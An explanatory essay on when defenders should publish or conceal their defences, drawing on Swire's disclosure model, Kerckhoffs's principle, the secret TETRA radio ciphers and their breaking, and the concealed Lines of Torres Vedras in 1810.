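# Publishing or Hiding Defences Against an Adversary Who Plans Ahead

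## What a defender can keep secret, and why it is disputed

Anyone who protects something, whether with a lock, a fort or a computer program, has to decide how much to reveal about the protection. Two well-known maxims conflict. Cryptographers (the designers of ciphers) and many programmers hold that there is "no security through obscurity". They argue that a defence is weak if it works only while the enemy doesn't know about it, and that outsiders who can inspect a defence will help to find its faults. Soldiers and intelligence officers have a slogan from the Second World War, "loose lips sink ships", because an enemy who learns when a convoy sails can lie in wait for it.

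The choice between publishing and hiding a defence matters most against a planning adversary, who studies the defence first and decides where, when and how to attack based on what it learns. A burglar who spends a month studying one house is a planning adversary, and he can use almost anything the owner reveals. A thief who walks down a street trying every car door never reads what car makers publish, so it makes little difference to him.

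### Existence, design, layout and key

Part of the dispute comes from treating disclosure as all or nothing. In 2004, an article by the law professor Peter Swire set the two maxims against each other. Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on a letter from a reader, David Byrden, who thought the contrast too crude. Byrden pointed out that people who argue for disclosure still want to keep some things secret. They would publish how an encryption system works but keep the keys to themselves.

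A defender can try to hide four things, and a family with a safe at home has all of them. The first is the safe's existence. The second is its design, meaning its make and how its lock works. The third is the layout, which here means that the safe is behind the wardrobe in the back bedroom. The fourth is the key, here the combination, a small secret that the family can easily change. These differ greatly in how hard it is to recover from a leak. The family can set a new combination in a minute, but moving the safe takes a builder and a day, and changing the design means buying another safe. Once a burglar knows that the safe exists, the family cannot make its existence secret from him again.

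Kerckhoffs's principle, stated in 1883 for military ciphers, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle does not settle whether to publish a design, because one that would survive disclosure can still be kept secret. For example, a family should buy a safe that would defeat a burglar who has read the manual, but it can still keep the manual from him. "Security through obscurity", used strictly, means relying on the attacker's ignorance of the design or layout as a main protection, so the term does not apply to a family that keeps quiet about an already strong safe.

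*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons for relying on a secret key rather than a secret method. Defenders can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage from one leak, but they can seldom vary the method. They can also calculate how hard a key will be to guess if they pick it at random. With three numbers from 0 to 99 there are a million combinations, and a burglar who tries one every ten seconds needs about 58 days on average. Nobody can calculate in the same way how likely he is to guess how an unfamiliar lock works. The post also concedes that some defenders have no key to rely on. A navy that has to get a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship, so it hides the route, which is a secret about layout. On this view, the military breaks Kerckhoffs's principle mostly because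 it has no alternative.

*Security Through Obscurity*, published by CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, accepts secrecy as a supporting defence. Its writer takes some of the blame for popularising the title phrase in 1990 and 1991, and thinks the usual reading of it is wrong. Hiding things makes an attacker work harder, and the probing needed to get past the secrecy may give him away. The mistake is to rely on secrecy as the primary protection, because little or no protection remains once the secret is out.

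### Swire's model

Swire was the Clinton administration's chief privacy official until January 2001, and worked there on encryption and the security of government computers. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each maxim is right. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of the paper, the model starts from two effects that any disclosure can have. It may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be small or large, which makes four situations.

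| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public Domain | Open Source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military/Intelligence | Information Sharing |

In the Open Source situation, the defender should publish, because attackers learn little that they could not find for themselves and friendly readers improve the defence. In the Military situation, the defender should keep quiet, because publication helps the enemy and hardly anyone on the defender's own side, where the chain of command can already tell the people who need to know. In the Public Domain situation, which covers facts such as the position of a bridge on a road map, publication changes little either way. In the Information Sharing situation, publication greatly helps both attackers and other defenders, so the defender wants to reach other defenders without reaching attackers,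 which may not be possible.

The two maxims belong to different boxes. To tell which box a given secret is in, Swire looked at how long the secret stays useful. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, lists three factors: whether the attacker is attacking for the first time or repeatedly, how much it can learn from an attack, and how far it can communicate what it learned to other attackers. Two further considerations appear throughout the draft's main example, a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom.

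The hidden feature has to work on the first attack. A trespasser who does not know about a pit may well fall in. A high wall or a mass of tanks on an open plain in daylight gains almost nothing from concealment, because whether the attacker gets through depends on his strength.

Secrecy also protects less as the number of attacks grows, because attackers can learn from each one. A trespasser who has jumped clear of the pit once will step round it on the way out and on every later visit. Swire contrasted an assault on a walled city, where an army must cross hostile country and lose men, with an attack on a firewall (a program that filters the traffic entering a network), where one person can send thousands of probes from home. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month.

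How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on which feature is hidden. Falling into a hidden pit reveals it, but a burglar can be filmed many times without finding out where the camera is, unless the owner publishes the pictures. For this reason, Swire thought that secrecy about surveillance loses less of its value than other kinds of secrecy when defences move from the physical world to computers.

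Secrecy also depends on whether attackers can communicate. A trespasser who dies alone in the pit can't warn the next one, but if he has a radio or friends watching, the others learn about it. Swire compared this to video games, where one player finds the way past a difficult barrier and websites spread it across the world almost at once.

Finally, the defender may be able to change the defence between attacks. If the owner fills in some pits and digs others at random, attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier attacks, even if they have a perfect map of last week's pits.

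Swire put no figures on these factors, and Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks them only as high or low. A toy calculation shows how they combine. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *q* of revealing the secret, that attackers share what they find, and that the attempts are independent. After *n* attempts the secret survives with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, the secret survives ten attempts 99 per cent of the time, but survives 10,000 attempts only about once in 22,000. The same secret can therefore work against an army that makes few attempts and fail against attackers on the internet who make many. In these terms, a feature that gives little away has a low *q*, communication adds every attacker's attempts into one *n*, and altering the defence resets *n* to zero.

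Swire gives roughly this explanation for why computer people distrust secrecy. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face repeated attacks that take little effort, by people who share what they learn. The case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of the defence, and spreads good defences to others. Swire thought one or more of these assumptions would often fail in practice, so he did not conclude that openness is always better, even for these systems.

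### Aitel's objection

On 31 August 2004 Swire announced the paper on Full Disclosure, a computer security mailing list, and asked for comments. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, replied the next morning. Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, called the work "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), and argued that analogies between the physical world and the world of information break down. People notice when somebody steals a chair but may well not notice when somebody breaks into their computer.

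He singled out a passage in which Swire imagined a program with twelve routes to misuse, eleven of them trapped so that the program freezes permanently. Swire wrote that a hacker with a single copy would find it too risky to experiment, just as a trespasser would if eleven of twelve paths had pits. To anyone who does this for a living, that is plainly wrong, because a hacker can run the same copy as often as he likes.

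Swire (2004) answered within hours in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*. He granted that information, unlike a chair, can be copied, but asked whether that changes everything about security. His paper already held that computer and physical security often differ, and it traced the difference to the number of attacks, learning and communication, factors also present in some physical situations. A day later, in *Security & Obscurity: physical-world analogies* (2004), he added a practical reason for a common framework: officials and managers have to decide every day what to keep secret, and most of them will never be experts. He admitted that the frozen program example could be better written, but thought Aitel had conceded the main point, that secrecy fails if attackers can try again without limit, as the model predicted.

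Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity: First-time attacks and lawyer jokes*, did not accept that he had conceded anything and replied that he and Swire were using "attack" in different senses. Swire meant an assault on a live target. Security researchers also use the word for analysing a program on their own machine, where they control it completely and can return it to any earlier state. Aitel also complained that Swire had not defined "effective" secrecy or offered any test of the claim.

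Aitel was right about the example, but his distinction improves the model more than it damages it. Free and unlimited rehearsal is an extreme case of repeated attack, so the model still gives the right answer if rehearsals are counted as attacks. Counting only attacks on the real target would be badly misleading, because an adversary who plans ahead and owns a copy may know where every trap is before the first real attack. How much a defender can keep secret therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can get a copy. Aitel conceded that web applications, which run on somebody else's machine, are one of the few classes of software that attackers cannot copy.

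The stolen chair objection is also stronger than Swire's reply allowed. A defender who does not know that a secret has leaked has no reason to change the defence, so the attacker can keep using what he knows as long as he keeps quiet. The complaint about testing also stands. Shostack, who liked the paper, thought that how much an attacker learns from each attempt was especially hard to estimate, and warned that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. The model is best treated as a list of things to check.

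### What to ask of a secret

For any particular defence, the list comes down to five questions.

A defender can hide a defence's existence, design, layout or key. People on both sides of the dispute say "the system" when they mean only one of these.

Whether a defender can keep a secret depends partly on who else needs to know it. An army can identify its own members and order them to act, but a software company with millions of customers cannot tell them all about a repair without hackers hearing of it too. Sometimes the secret is meant to keep information from competitors rather than attackers. The Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A firm that wants to keep its methods from rivals can easily give security as the reason.

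Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years have become more likely to leak. A short-lived secret may still be useful if the defender needs it for only a week.

An attacker may gain nothing from learning about a defence if attackers already knew of it, though Shostack noted that it is hard to judge what information circulates underground. Disclosure can even help the defender, because an attacker who sees in advance that a defence is strong may decide not to attack.

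And what did the defender lose by hiding it? The usual answer is the help of friendly strangers, and for decades it rested on practitioners' experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous model of it. Good hackers, who report flaws, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them, choose which systems to examine. "Open" systems cost nothing to examine and "closed" ones cost something. Among the hackers who examine a given system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability

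*pᵢ* = *w*(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *w*(*sⱼ*),

where *s* is skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Good and bad hackers draw their skill from the same distribution, so the result does not depend on the criminals being cleverer. It depends on their being better paid. Suppose that a flaw is worth 10 to a good hacker and 100 to a bad one, that each has an even chance of finding it first, and that examining the closed system costs 20. The good hacker expects 5 and stays away, while the bad one expects 50 and goes in. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by switching, a bad hacker is likelier to get to a closed system's flaws first than to an open system's, and a good hacker is less likely to.

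The proof needs a good many potential hackers, because a closed system that nobody examines is safe for the time being. If five hackers on average target a system, the chance that none does is at most 0.7 per cent. If the average is one half, that limit rises to about 60 per cent, and obscurity might protect a little-known product. The proof also needs at least some good hackers who can examine open systems at no cost. If examination costs everyone even a little, the theorem does not immediately carry over, though Park and Park still expect openness to win in practice. Above all, the model concerns flaws that a stranger can find and an owner can then repair. Few strangers offer to test the walls of a fort, so its commander loses much less by hiding them.

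## Ciphers: public methods and secret keys

The best-known argument for publishing a defence comes from nineteenth-century military telegraphy. Armies had begun to send orders by wire, and an enemy who tapped the wire could copy them. In 1870 the Germans besieging Paris found a French telegraph cable in the Seine, and German newspapers later described how much the besiegers had gained because the French had no secure cipher. A decade later, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought French ciphers were still poor. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he described how an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son read it within a few hours.

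Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use for years:

1. Nobody can break it in practice, even if a mathematician could in theory.
2. It does not need secrecy, and no harm follows if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. The users can remember the key and pass it on without written notes, and can change it whenever they like.
4. It works over the telegraph.
5. It is portable, and one person can operate it.
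6. It is easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

The second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. He used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, codebooks and devices that an operator needs to use the cipher, not to the key. An army has to issue these to many people, any of whom may lose his copy in battle. Kerckhoffs stressed that this can happen without a traitor, though ciphers were also stolen. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

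Secrecy caused problems even when nothing leaked. The French army's codebook had to stay secret, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it, although some generals wanted every regiment and outpost to have a cipher. Kerckhoffs also thought that officers who had never studied codebreaking would keep making the mistakes that give away a good cipher's key. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked it.

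Some officers thought Kerckhoffs was asking too much. They argued that an order in battle matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes four hours to break is good enough, and the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, he can instantly read every other message in the same key. He also doubted that armies would change their keys as often as they should, and called being able to change them a deceptive advantage in a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who quote the second requirement often forget the part of the third about replacing keys. The second requirement makes little sense without that part, because once a defender publishes the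 method, security depends entirely on the key.

### Why the key should be the secret

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs, that a defender should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily, because each one is a place where the system can fail.

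A key suits this rule, and designers can calculate its strength as they can for a safe's combination. A key of *n* bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2ⁿ possible values. Adding one bit doubles the work for an attacker who has to try them all, but adds almost no work for the defender. Experts now recommend at least 128 bits, according to *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025).

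A thief who steals the key to one city's police radios can listen only to that city. If security depends on keeping the method secret instead, one stolen radio reveals the method used by every city that bought the same model.

After a leak, an operator can send new keys to its radios over the air. To replace the method, it has to update or replace every radio, and old radios can't talk to new ones during the changeover unless both keep using the leaked method.

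All this assumes that trying every key is the attacker's best option. If the method has a flaw that allows a shortcut, a long key does not guarantee security. So someone has to look for shortcuts before the enemy does, and the dispute about publishing ciphers is largely about who should do the looking.

### TETRA: a secret cipher in millions of radios

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for the radios that police forces, ambulance crews, soldiers, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995 and published most of the specification, but kept the ciphers secret. The cipher TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. Hardly anyone used a fourth, TEA4.

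ETSI guarded the ciphers carefully. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) explain in *All cops are broadcasting* that only approved manufacturers could see them. These manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and protect their radios against reverse engineering (working out a design by taking the product apart). For TEA2, even firms that repaired or destroyed the radios needed a licence. But manufacturers were also selling millions of radios that contained the ciphers.

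The three researchers, who work at the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, used an ordinary Motorola radio. Its software held the ciphers in encrypted form, and a chip decrypted them in a protected area that the rest of the radio could not read. A flaw in the radio's command interface let the researchers run their own code on the main processor. They could then take over a second processor because nobody had switched on the barrier between the two. They still could not read the protected area, but they could time the decryption inside it. They cleared part of a lookup table from the chip's fast memory, which slowed decryption very slightly whenever the chip used that part. The parts it used depended on the key, so the researchers could work out the key by averaging the times over thousands of runs. They then decrypted the ciphers and rewrote them in ordinary code.

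Researchers found that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so an attacker has to try about 4.3 billion keys instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴. A single graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. At that rate, trying every 80-bit key would have taken about 460 million years. The attacker can recognise the right key by using routine messages that the network sends several times, encrypted differently each time, because only the right key decrypts all the copies to the same text. The attack needs only a receiver and a recording, so the victim cannot notice it.

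The manufacturers already knew about the key reduction. According to Crypto Museum, one of the developers said it was in ETSI's specification and plain to see in the code. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about the sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran, which described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Meijer and colleagues also learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and had seen the same weakness, but did not intend to publish. The people who relied on the radios didn't know, and the secrecy harmed them by stopping them from finding out that they needed something better.

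ETSI (2023) denied that this was a backdoor (a deliberate hidden way in), saying that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, gave the journalist Kim Zetter the same explanation in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. When Zetter asked why ETSI had not told customers the true strength, he answered that the algorithms were private. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that ETSI could have met the export rules with an openly 32-bit key, so the rules may explain why the cipher was weak but not why it looked strong.

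Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. If computers double in speed every 18 months, which was his own rule of thumb, a search that now takes 52 seconds would then have taken about two months on one machine, or a day on sixty. That would have stopped an amateur but not a government. He said there was no evidence of attacks on TETRA, but eavesdropping on radio traffic would not leave any.

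One of the weaknesses found in 2023 was in the part of the TETRA standard that ETSI had published. TETRA radios set their clocks by a broadcast that anyone can forge. An attacker who sets a radio's clock back can make it repeat the stream of bits it used to scramble an earlier message, and so recover that message, whichever cipher the radio uses. Anyone could have found this weakness in the 1990s, but apparently nobody reported it. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy of the ciphers discouraged researchers from studying any of the system. That is plausible, but the case also shows that publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it.

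ETSI's remedy for users of TEA1 was end-to-end encryption, a second layer of scrambling that only the sender and the recipient can undo. The makers of this second layer also kept their designs secret, so researchers at Midnight Blue next extracted one from a Sepura radio. Bokslag (2025) presented the results at a hacker camp in the Netherlands. The researchers had found a version that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The weakness lay in how the secret design prepared the key for AES, the underlying cipher, which is public and strong. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) adds that an attacker without any key could insert speech that the recipient could not tell from real speech, and that one repair for the 2023 flaws was insufficient. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, quoted a press report saying it was unclear who used the weakened version, or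 whether those users knew it was weak.

The table shows how many trials are needed after each of these reductions. The times assume one graphics card running at the speed measured for TEA1. Other ciphers would run faster or slower, so only the first time listed is exact.

| Effective key | Example | Keys to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | TEA1 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 52 seconds |
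| 56 bits | Weakened end-to-end version | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 28 years |
| 80 bits | What TEA1 appeared to offer | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 460 million years |
| 128 bits | AES with a 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²³ years |

A thousand cards would get through 56 bits in about ten days, which is within the means of a government or a well-funded gang.

TEA1 has been hard to repair, as the argument for replaceable keys predicts. Meijer and colleagues say that no change to the cipher can remove the weakness and still work with existing radios, and that many operators will find it infeasible to move a whole network to another cipher. However, operators don't always replace keys either. In one common type of TETRA network, all the radios share a key that the operator should change every few weeks, and Alich and colleagues report that many operators never do.

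### Earlier failures, and the contest for AES

Before TETRA, A5/1, the cipher that protected calls on GSM mobile phones, was also secret at first. After it became public, Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner showed in 2000 that an ordinary PC could break it in real time. The chip maker NXP also kept its cipher secret in MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that many cities used for bus and train fares. Around 2008 researchers recovered the design, partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope, and soon found ways to clone cards. The key was only 48 bits long, and flaws in the cipher let attackers find it without trying every possibility. Both secret designs were inside products that anyone could buy.

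The United States chose its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in public. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs. It accepted fifteen candidates, published them all and asked people to attack them. Analysts found serious weaknesses in several. The institute cut the field to five, and in 2000 it picked Rijndael, the work of two Belgians. In 2011 researchers published an attack that reduced the work of breaking the 128-bit version from 2¹²⁸ trials to about 2¹²⁶, which is still far too many to carry out.

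Besides publishing designs, the contest gave each team a reason to break its rivals' entries, and an academic could make a name by breaking any of them. TETRA's public protocol offered no such reward, which may be why its clock flaw lasted for a quarter of a century. In Park and Park's model, well-meaning hackers examine open systems because they lose nothing by doing so. The model leaves out how much depends on someone thinking the system is worth the trouble.

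ETSI eventually decided to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new. Zetter reports in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that about 30 member organisations agreed to this in 2023, and that ETSI cited AES as an example of what public scrutiny achieves. The new ciphers, published in 2024, use Rijndael internally. According to Alich and colleagues, one of them, TEA7, takes a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of strength, which buyers can now find out because the cipher is public.

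### Why intelligence agencies still keep some ciphers secret

Intelligence agencies employ some of the world's best cryptographers and still classify some of their ciphers. They design these ciphers to survive disclosure but keep them secret anyway, which Petitcolas notes Kerckhoffs's principle allows. An enemy who intercepts messages in an unknown cipher can't look for a shortcut to breaking it until he works out the method, which he may never do without capturing a machine.

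Skipjack shows that an agency can design a strong cipher in secret. The US National Security Agency designed it for an encryption chip that the government announced in 1993, and classified the design. The agency let a small panel of outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they concluded that its strength did not depend on secrecy. When the agency declassified Skipjack in 1998, outsiders quickly found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no practical attack on the full cipher. The panel was right, though the cipher's safety margin was narrower than a cautious designer would like.

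Among TETRA's other ciphers, Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2 itself. TEA3 came closer to being broken. Alich and colleagues discovered that the part of it that handles the key splits into two halves, so its output repeats far sooner than it should. If a number that changes with each transmission had been at least 32 bits long instead of 29, they could have recovered about three-quarters of all possible keys faster than by general methods. A designer would want to know about such an oddity before the radios went on sale. Meijer and colleagues accept that secret ciphers need not be fatal so long as nobody relies on the secrecy.

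An agency can reasonably keep the design of a sound cipher secret if competent reviewers have checked it, those reviewers act in the users' interest, and the users learn how strong it really is. TEA1 shows that competent review alone is not enough. Members of ETSI's own expert group had evaluated it, and its weakness was obvious to anyone who saw the design. An agency that makes ciphers for its own government meets these conditions more easily than a standards body that sells abroad under export controls. The agency can also control who gets the machines.

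Even then, nobody can say whether classification delays an enemy by a month or by thirty years, since he won't announce that he has captured a machine. Agencies also don't seem to think classification is essential, because in 2003 the US government approved AES, whose design is public, for protecting information up to top secret.

### What changes when the defence is a wall

Most of the argument for publishing ciphers fails when the defence is a fort. A fort's commander can change the password at the gate, but the password does little against an army. The defence depends mostly on the walls, the guns and the ground, which he can't rearrange overnight. He would be better off relying on a small secret that he could replace easily, but he doesn't have one. Some guards can draw their patrol times at random, which works rather like a key, but nobody can vary the terrain this way.

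Ciphers and forts also fail differently. A codebreaker who finds the key can read every message that uses it, and the victim keeps sending more, so the officers who told Kerckhoffs that a few hours of secrecy were enough were wrong about ciphers. An army that breaks through a fort's outer ditch is in plain view, has probably lost men, and still faces the rest of the garrison, which can move to meet it. The officers would have had a better case about forts, because a surprise that delays the attackers for an afternoon may give reinforcements time to arrive.

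Finally, an attacker can't buy a copy of a military defence to test. Midnight Blue could run its timing test on a radio thousands of times before anybody knew it was looking. An attacking general can send spies and study maps, but to find out how the guns cover a particular slope, he may have to send men up it.

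## The Lines of Torres Vedras: a fortification hidden until the enemy arrived

In October 1810 a French army of more than 50,000 men marched on Lisbon, hoping to force the British to fight or evacuate by sea. It found its way blocked by a belt of hilltop forts, which the British had spent a year building from the Atlantic to the river Tagus. The Lines of Torres Vedras, named after a town along them, are a standard example of a fixed defence that gained from secrecy. The French commander, Marshal André Masséna, heard of them nine days before he saw them, and the news encouraged him, although BHS Portugal's *1811*, a short account by the British Historical Society of Portugal, says he had no idea that they existed.

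### A year of building

Napoleon's armies had invaded Portugal in 1807 and 1809. The royal family had sailed to Brazil, leaving a council of Regency in Lisbon, and a British army under Viscount Wellington was defending the country. Wellington had gone into Spain in the summer of 1809 to fight beside the Spanish armies, and came back convinced that he could not rely on the Spanish government to feed his men or on its generals to carry out a plan. Dores Costa (2010), in *Conflictos entre Wellington y los gobernadores de Portugal*, argues that he chose to hold Lisbon because nowhere else in the peninsula gave him the same chance of resisting. Ships could supply his army there and take it away if he lost.

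On 20 October 1809 Wellington ordered Colonel Richard Fletcher, his chief engineer, to plan two successive lines of works north of Lisbon (Oman, 1908, *A History of the Peninsular War, Vol. 3*). History of War's *Lines of Torres Vedras* gives part of the credit for the idea to José Maria das Neves Costa, a Portuguese major who had surveyed the same hills in late 1808 and sent his proposals to the Regency the next spring.

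The Lines were chains of separate earthworks, most with three to six guns and a garrison of two or three hundred. Fletcher placed them so that their crossfire covered every likely approach. His men dammed a river to make six miles of bog, cut 2,000 yards of hillside into a cliff, and blocked ravines with tangled olive trees. They also pulled down houses and orchards that might have sheltered an attacker. The outer line ran for 29 miles and the inner one for 22, and a short third line protected the place where the army would embark if everything else failed. Wellington first intended the outer line only to delay the enemy, but the French came five or six months later than he had allowed for, and Fletcher used the extra time to turn the outer line into the main barrier.

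Fletcher had fewer than twenty engineer officers, so each directed a thousand or more labourers. The labourers were militiamen, hired workers, and conscripts from up to forty miles away. The whole work cost about £100,000.

RHLT's *The Lines of Torres*, published by the heritage route that now runs along the forts, lists 152 works, 600 guns and 140,000 defenders over 85 kilometres for the finished system. The length agrees with Oman's 53 miles for all three lines together, but the number of defenders looks too high. Oman counts 35,000 British, 24,500 Portuguese and 8,000 Spanish soldiers fit for duty, about 12,400 militiamen and gunners, and 2,000 marines, which makes roughly 82,000. He also estimates that at most 40,000 armed peasants had taken refuge behind the Lines, though he thought them of no use in the forts or in battle. Including them brings the total to about 122,000.

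Militia and other second-line troops held most of the forts, so Wellington's regular soldiers could wait behind the hills and march wherever the French attacked. Sailors working a chain of semaphores could send a message from one end of the outer line to the other in seven minutes.

### Masséna's invasion

Masséna set out from the frontier fortress of Almeida in September 1810. Wellington had ordered people in the French army's path to leave and to take away or destroy their food, carts, mills and boats. On 27 September the allies beat back a French attack on the ridge of Bussaco, but the French found a track around the ridge and Wellington retreated. On 1 October Masséna's men entered Coimbra, a city of 40,000 people, almost all of whom had fled. The soldiers wasted or looted much of the food left there.

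At Coimbra, some of Masséna's generals wanted to catch the British before they could embark. Marshal Ney and General Junot, who commanded two of the three army corps, wanted to stop, build up a base and wait for reinforcements. Masséna went on, leaving some 4,000 sick and wounded men with a tiny guard. Portuguese militia captured them all on 7 October.

Two days before that, the French had captured some British cavalrymen, who spoke freely of "the Lines" as their destination, not realising that their captors had never heard of them. Masséna, who wanted a battle, imagined a few field-works where Wellington would at last have to stand and fight. On 11 October his cavalry found fortifications running west from the Tagus as far as they could explore.

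Masséna arrived on 14 October and watched the British repel an attack on a barricade near the village of Sobral. He then rode along the front until one of the forts fired a single warning shot, when he lifted his hat to the gunners and moved out of range. That night Junot urged an assault, but Ney and Reynier, the other two corps commanders, opposed it, and Masséna never ordered one. His men fought only small actions in front of the forts. According to RHLT, more than a hundred men were killed on each side at Sobral on 12 October, but Oman counts 19 British casualties in total. He puts the losses on the 14th at 67 British and about 120 French. Oman's figures are probably more reliable, because he worked from the armies' casualty returns.

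Masséna stayed for a month, living on food that the Portuguese had failed to destroy. On the night of 14 November he withdrew up the Tagus to Santarém. He held out there until the beginning of March 1811, when hunger forced him to start his retreat from Portugal. He spent most of the winter at Santarém, although BHS Portugal places him in front of the Lines until the winter was over.

Oman's figures for the French army show where its losses fell.

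| Stage | French strength | Main causes of loss since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Almeida, September 1810 | 65,000 | |
| At Coimbra, early October | 57,000 | Bussaco, hard marching, poor food |
| After the militia retook Coimbra | 55,000 | Capture of the hospitals |
| Before the Lines, November | 50,000 | Sickness, desertion |
| Start of the retreat, March 1811 | Under 40,000 | Winter around Santarém |

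The last figure excludes about 6,000 men who joined in December. The drop of about 25,000 men matches the upper estimate in Williams (2023), *Wellington's biggest Peninsular War secret*. Fighting in front of the forts can account for only a few hundred of that drop.

### Who knew about the Lines

Thousands of people in Portugal must have known something about the works, because labourers had dug the ditches and householders had taken compensation for demolished homes. According to Oman, the great fort above Torres Vedras was so conspicuous that the public came to use the town's name for the whole system. Williams says the British hid the scale of the works and how the forts supported one another, but never tried to hide that they were building forts north of Lisbon, which was an ordinary thing for an army to do. Williams is a novelist introducing a spy story and cites no evidence, but Jones,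 one of the engineers, said much the same. In *Memoranda relative to the lines thrown up to cover Lisbon in 1810*, he recalled orders to keep the "extent and nature" of the works secret. So the design and layout were secret, but the existence of some kind of fortification was at most half secret.

The Regency certainly knew about the Lines. It had received Neves Costa's survey before Wellington wrote to Fletcher, and it had agreed to a plan to stop the French only in front of Lisbon. The British minister, Charles Stuart, joined the council in 1810. While Masséna was advancing from Coimbra, another member, a churchman known as the Principal Sousa, proposed that the Portuguese troops stay outside the Lines and fight in the open, which he could hardly have done without knowing that the Lines existed.

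Williams also repeats a claim, hard to believe in full, that the British government did not know about the Lines and was stunned when Wellington reported that he had retreated to them. Wellington had told the cabinet a year earlier that he thought he could protect Lisbon, though not the whole country. Some of the marines guarding the embarkation point had come from England for that purpose, so somebody in London knew at least about the works there. Ministers may still have had little idea of how large the other two lines had become.

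Wellington's own soldiers knew surprisingly little about the Lines. History of War repeats a story that some of Fletcher's engineers never realised their separate forts formed a single defensive system. Many senior officers expected the campaign to end with a hurried embarkation. By October, however, ordinary cavalrymen were talking about the Lines by name.

London newspapers were probably the most dangerous place for a leak. Dores Costa notes that Napoleon got most of his news of Masséna's army from them, so a good description of the forts could have reached Paris within weeks. Jones wrote that hardly even a vague paragraph about the Lines got into print. One or two may still have appeared, and Jones, as Fletcher's chief assistant, had reason to be proud of the secrecy. But nothing the papers printed put Masséna on his guard.

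The French also failed to learn what the terrain was like, though nobody was hiding it. Colonel Pelet, Masséna's closest aide, complained that they had been told to expect "undulating accessible plateaux" and found steep mountains and ravines. A French army under Junot had already occupied Lisbon in 1807 and 1808. According to Dores Costa, French officers had written reports on Portugal that might have helped, but these don't seem to have reached Masséna's staff.

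It was also hard to get messages across the country. Between mid-September and mid-November the French garrisons on the frontier heard nothing from Masséna, because Portuguese irregulars held the roads. The irregulars caught one of his aides, who had disguised himself as a shepherd. A French agent carrying a sketch of the forts out of Lisbon would have had to get past them too. Wellington's secret lasted partly because the thousands who shared it lived among people hostile to the French. The makers of TETRA radios lacked this protection because every radio they sold contained the secret.

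### Luring an army in and keeping it out

Masséna's ignorance of the Lines helped to bring him deep into country stripped of supplies, without heavy guns and with his road home cut. The forts then kept him out of Lisbon even after he had seen them. For a month he could study them from his outposts, and he still would not attack. The Lines were a sound defence by the standard Kerckhoffs set for ciphers, which was that they should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system.

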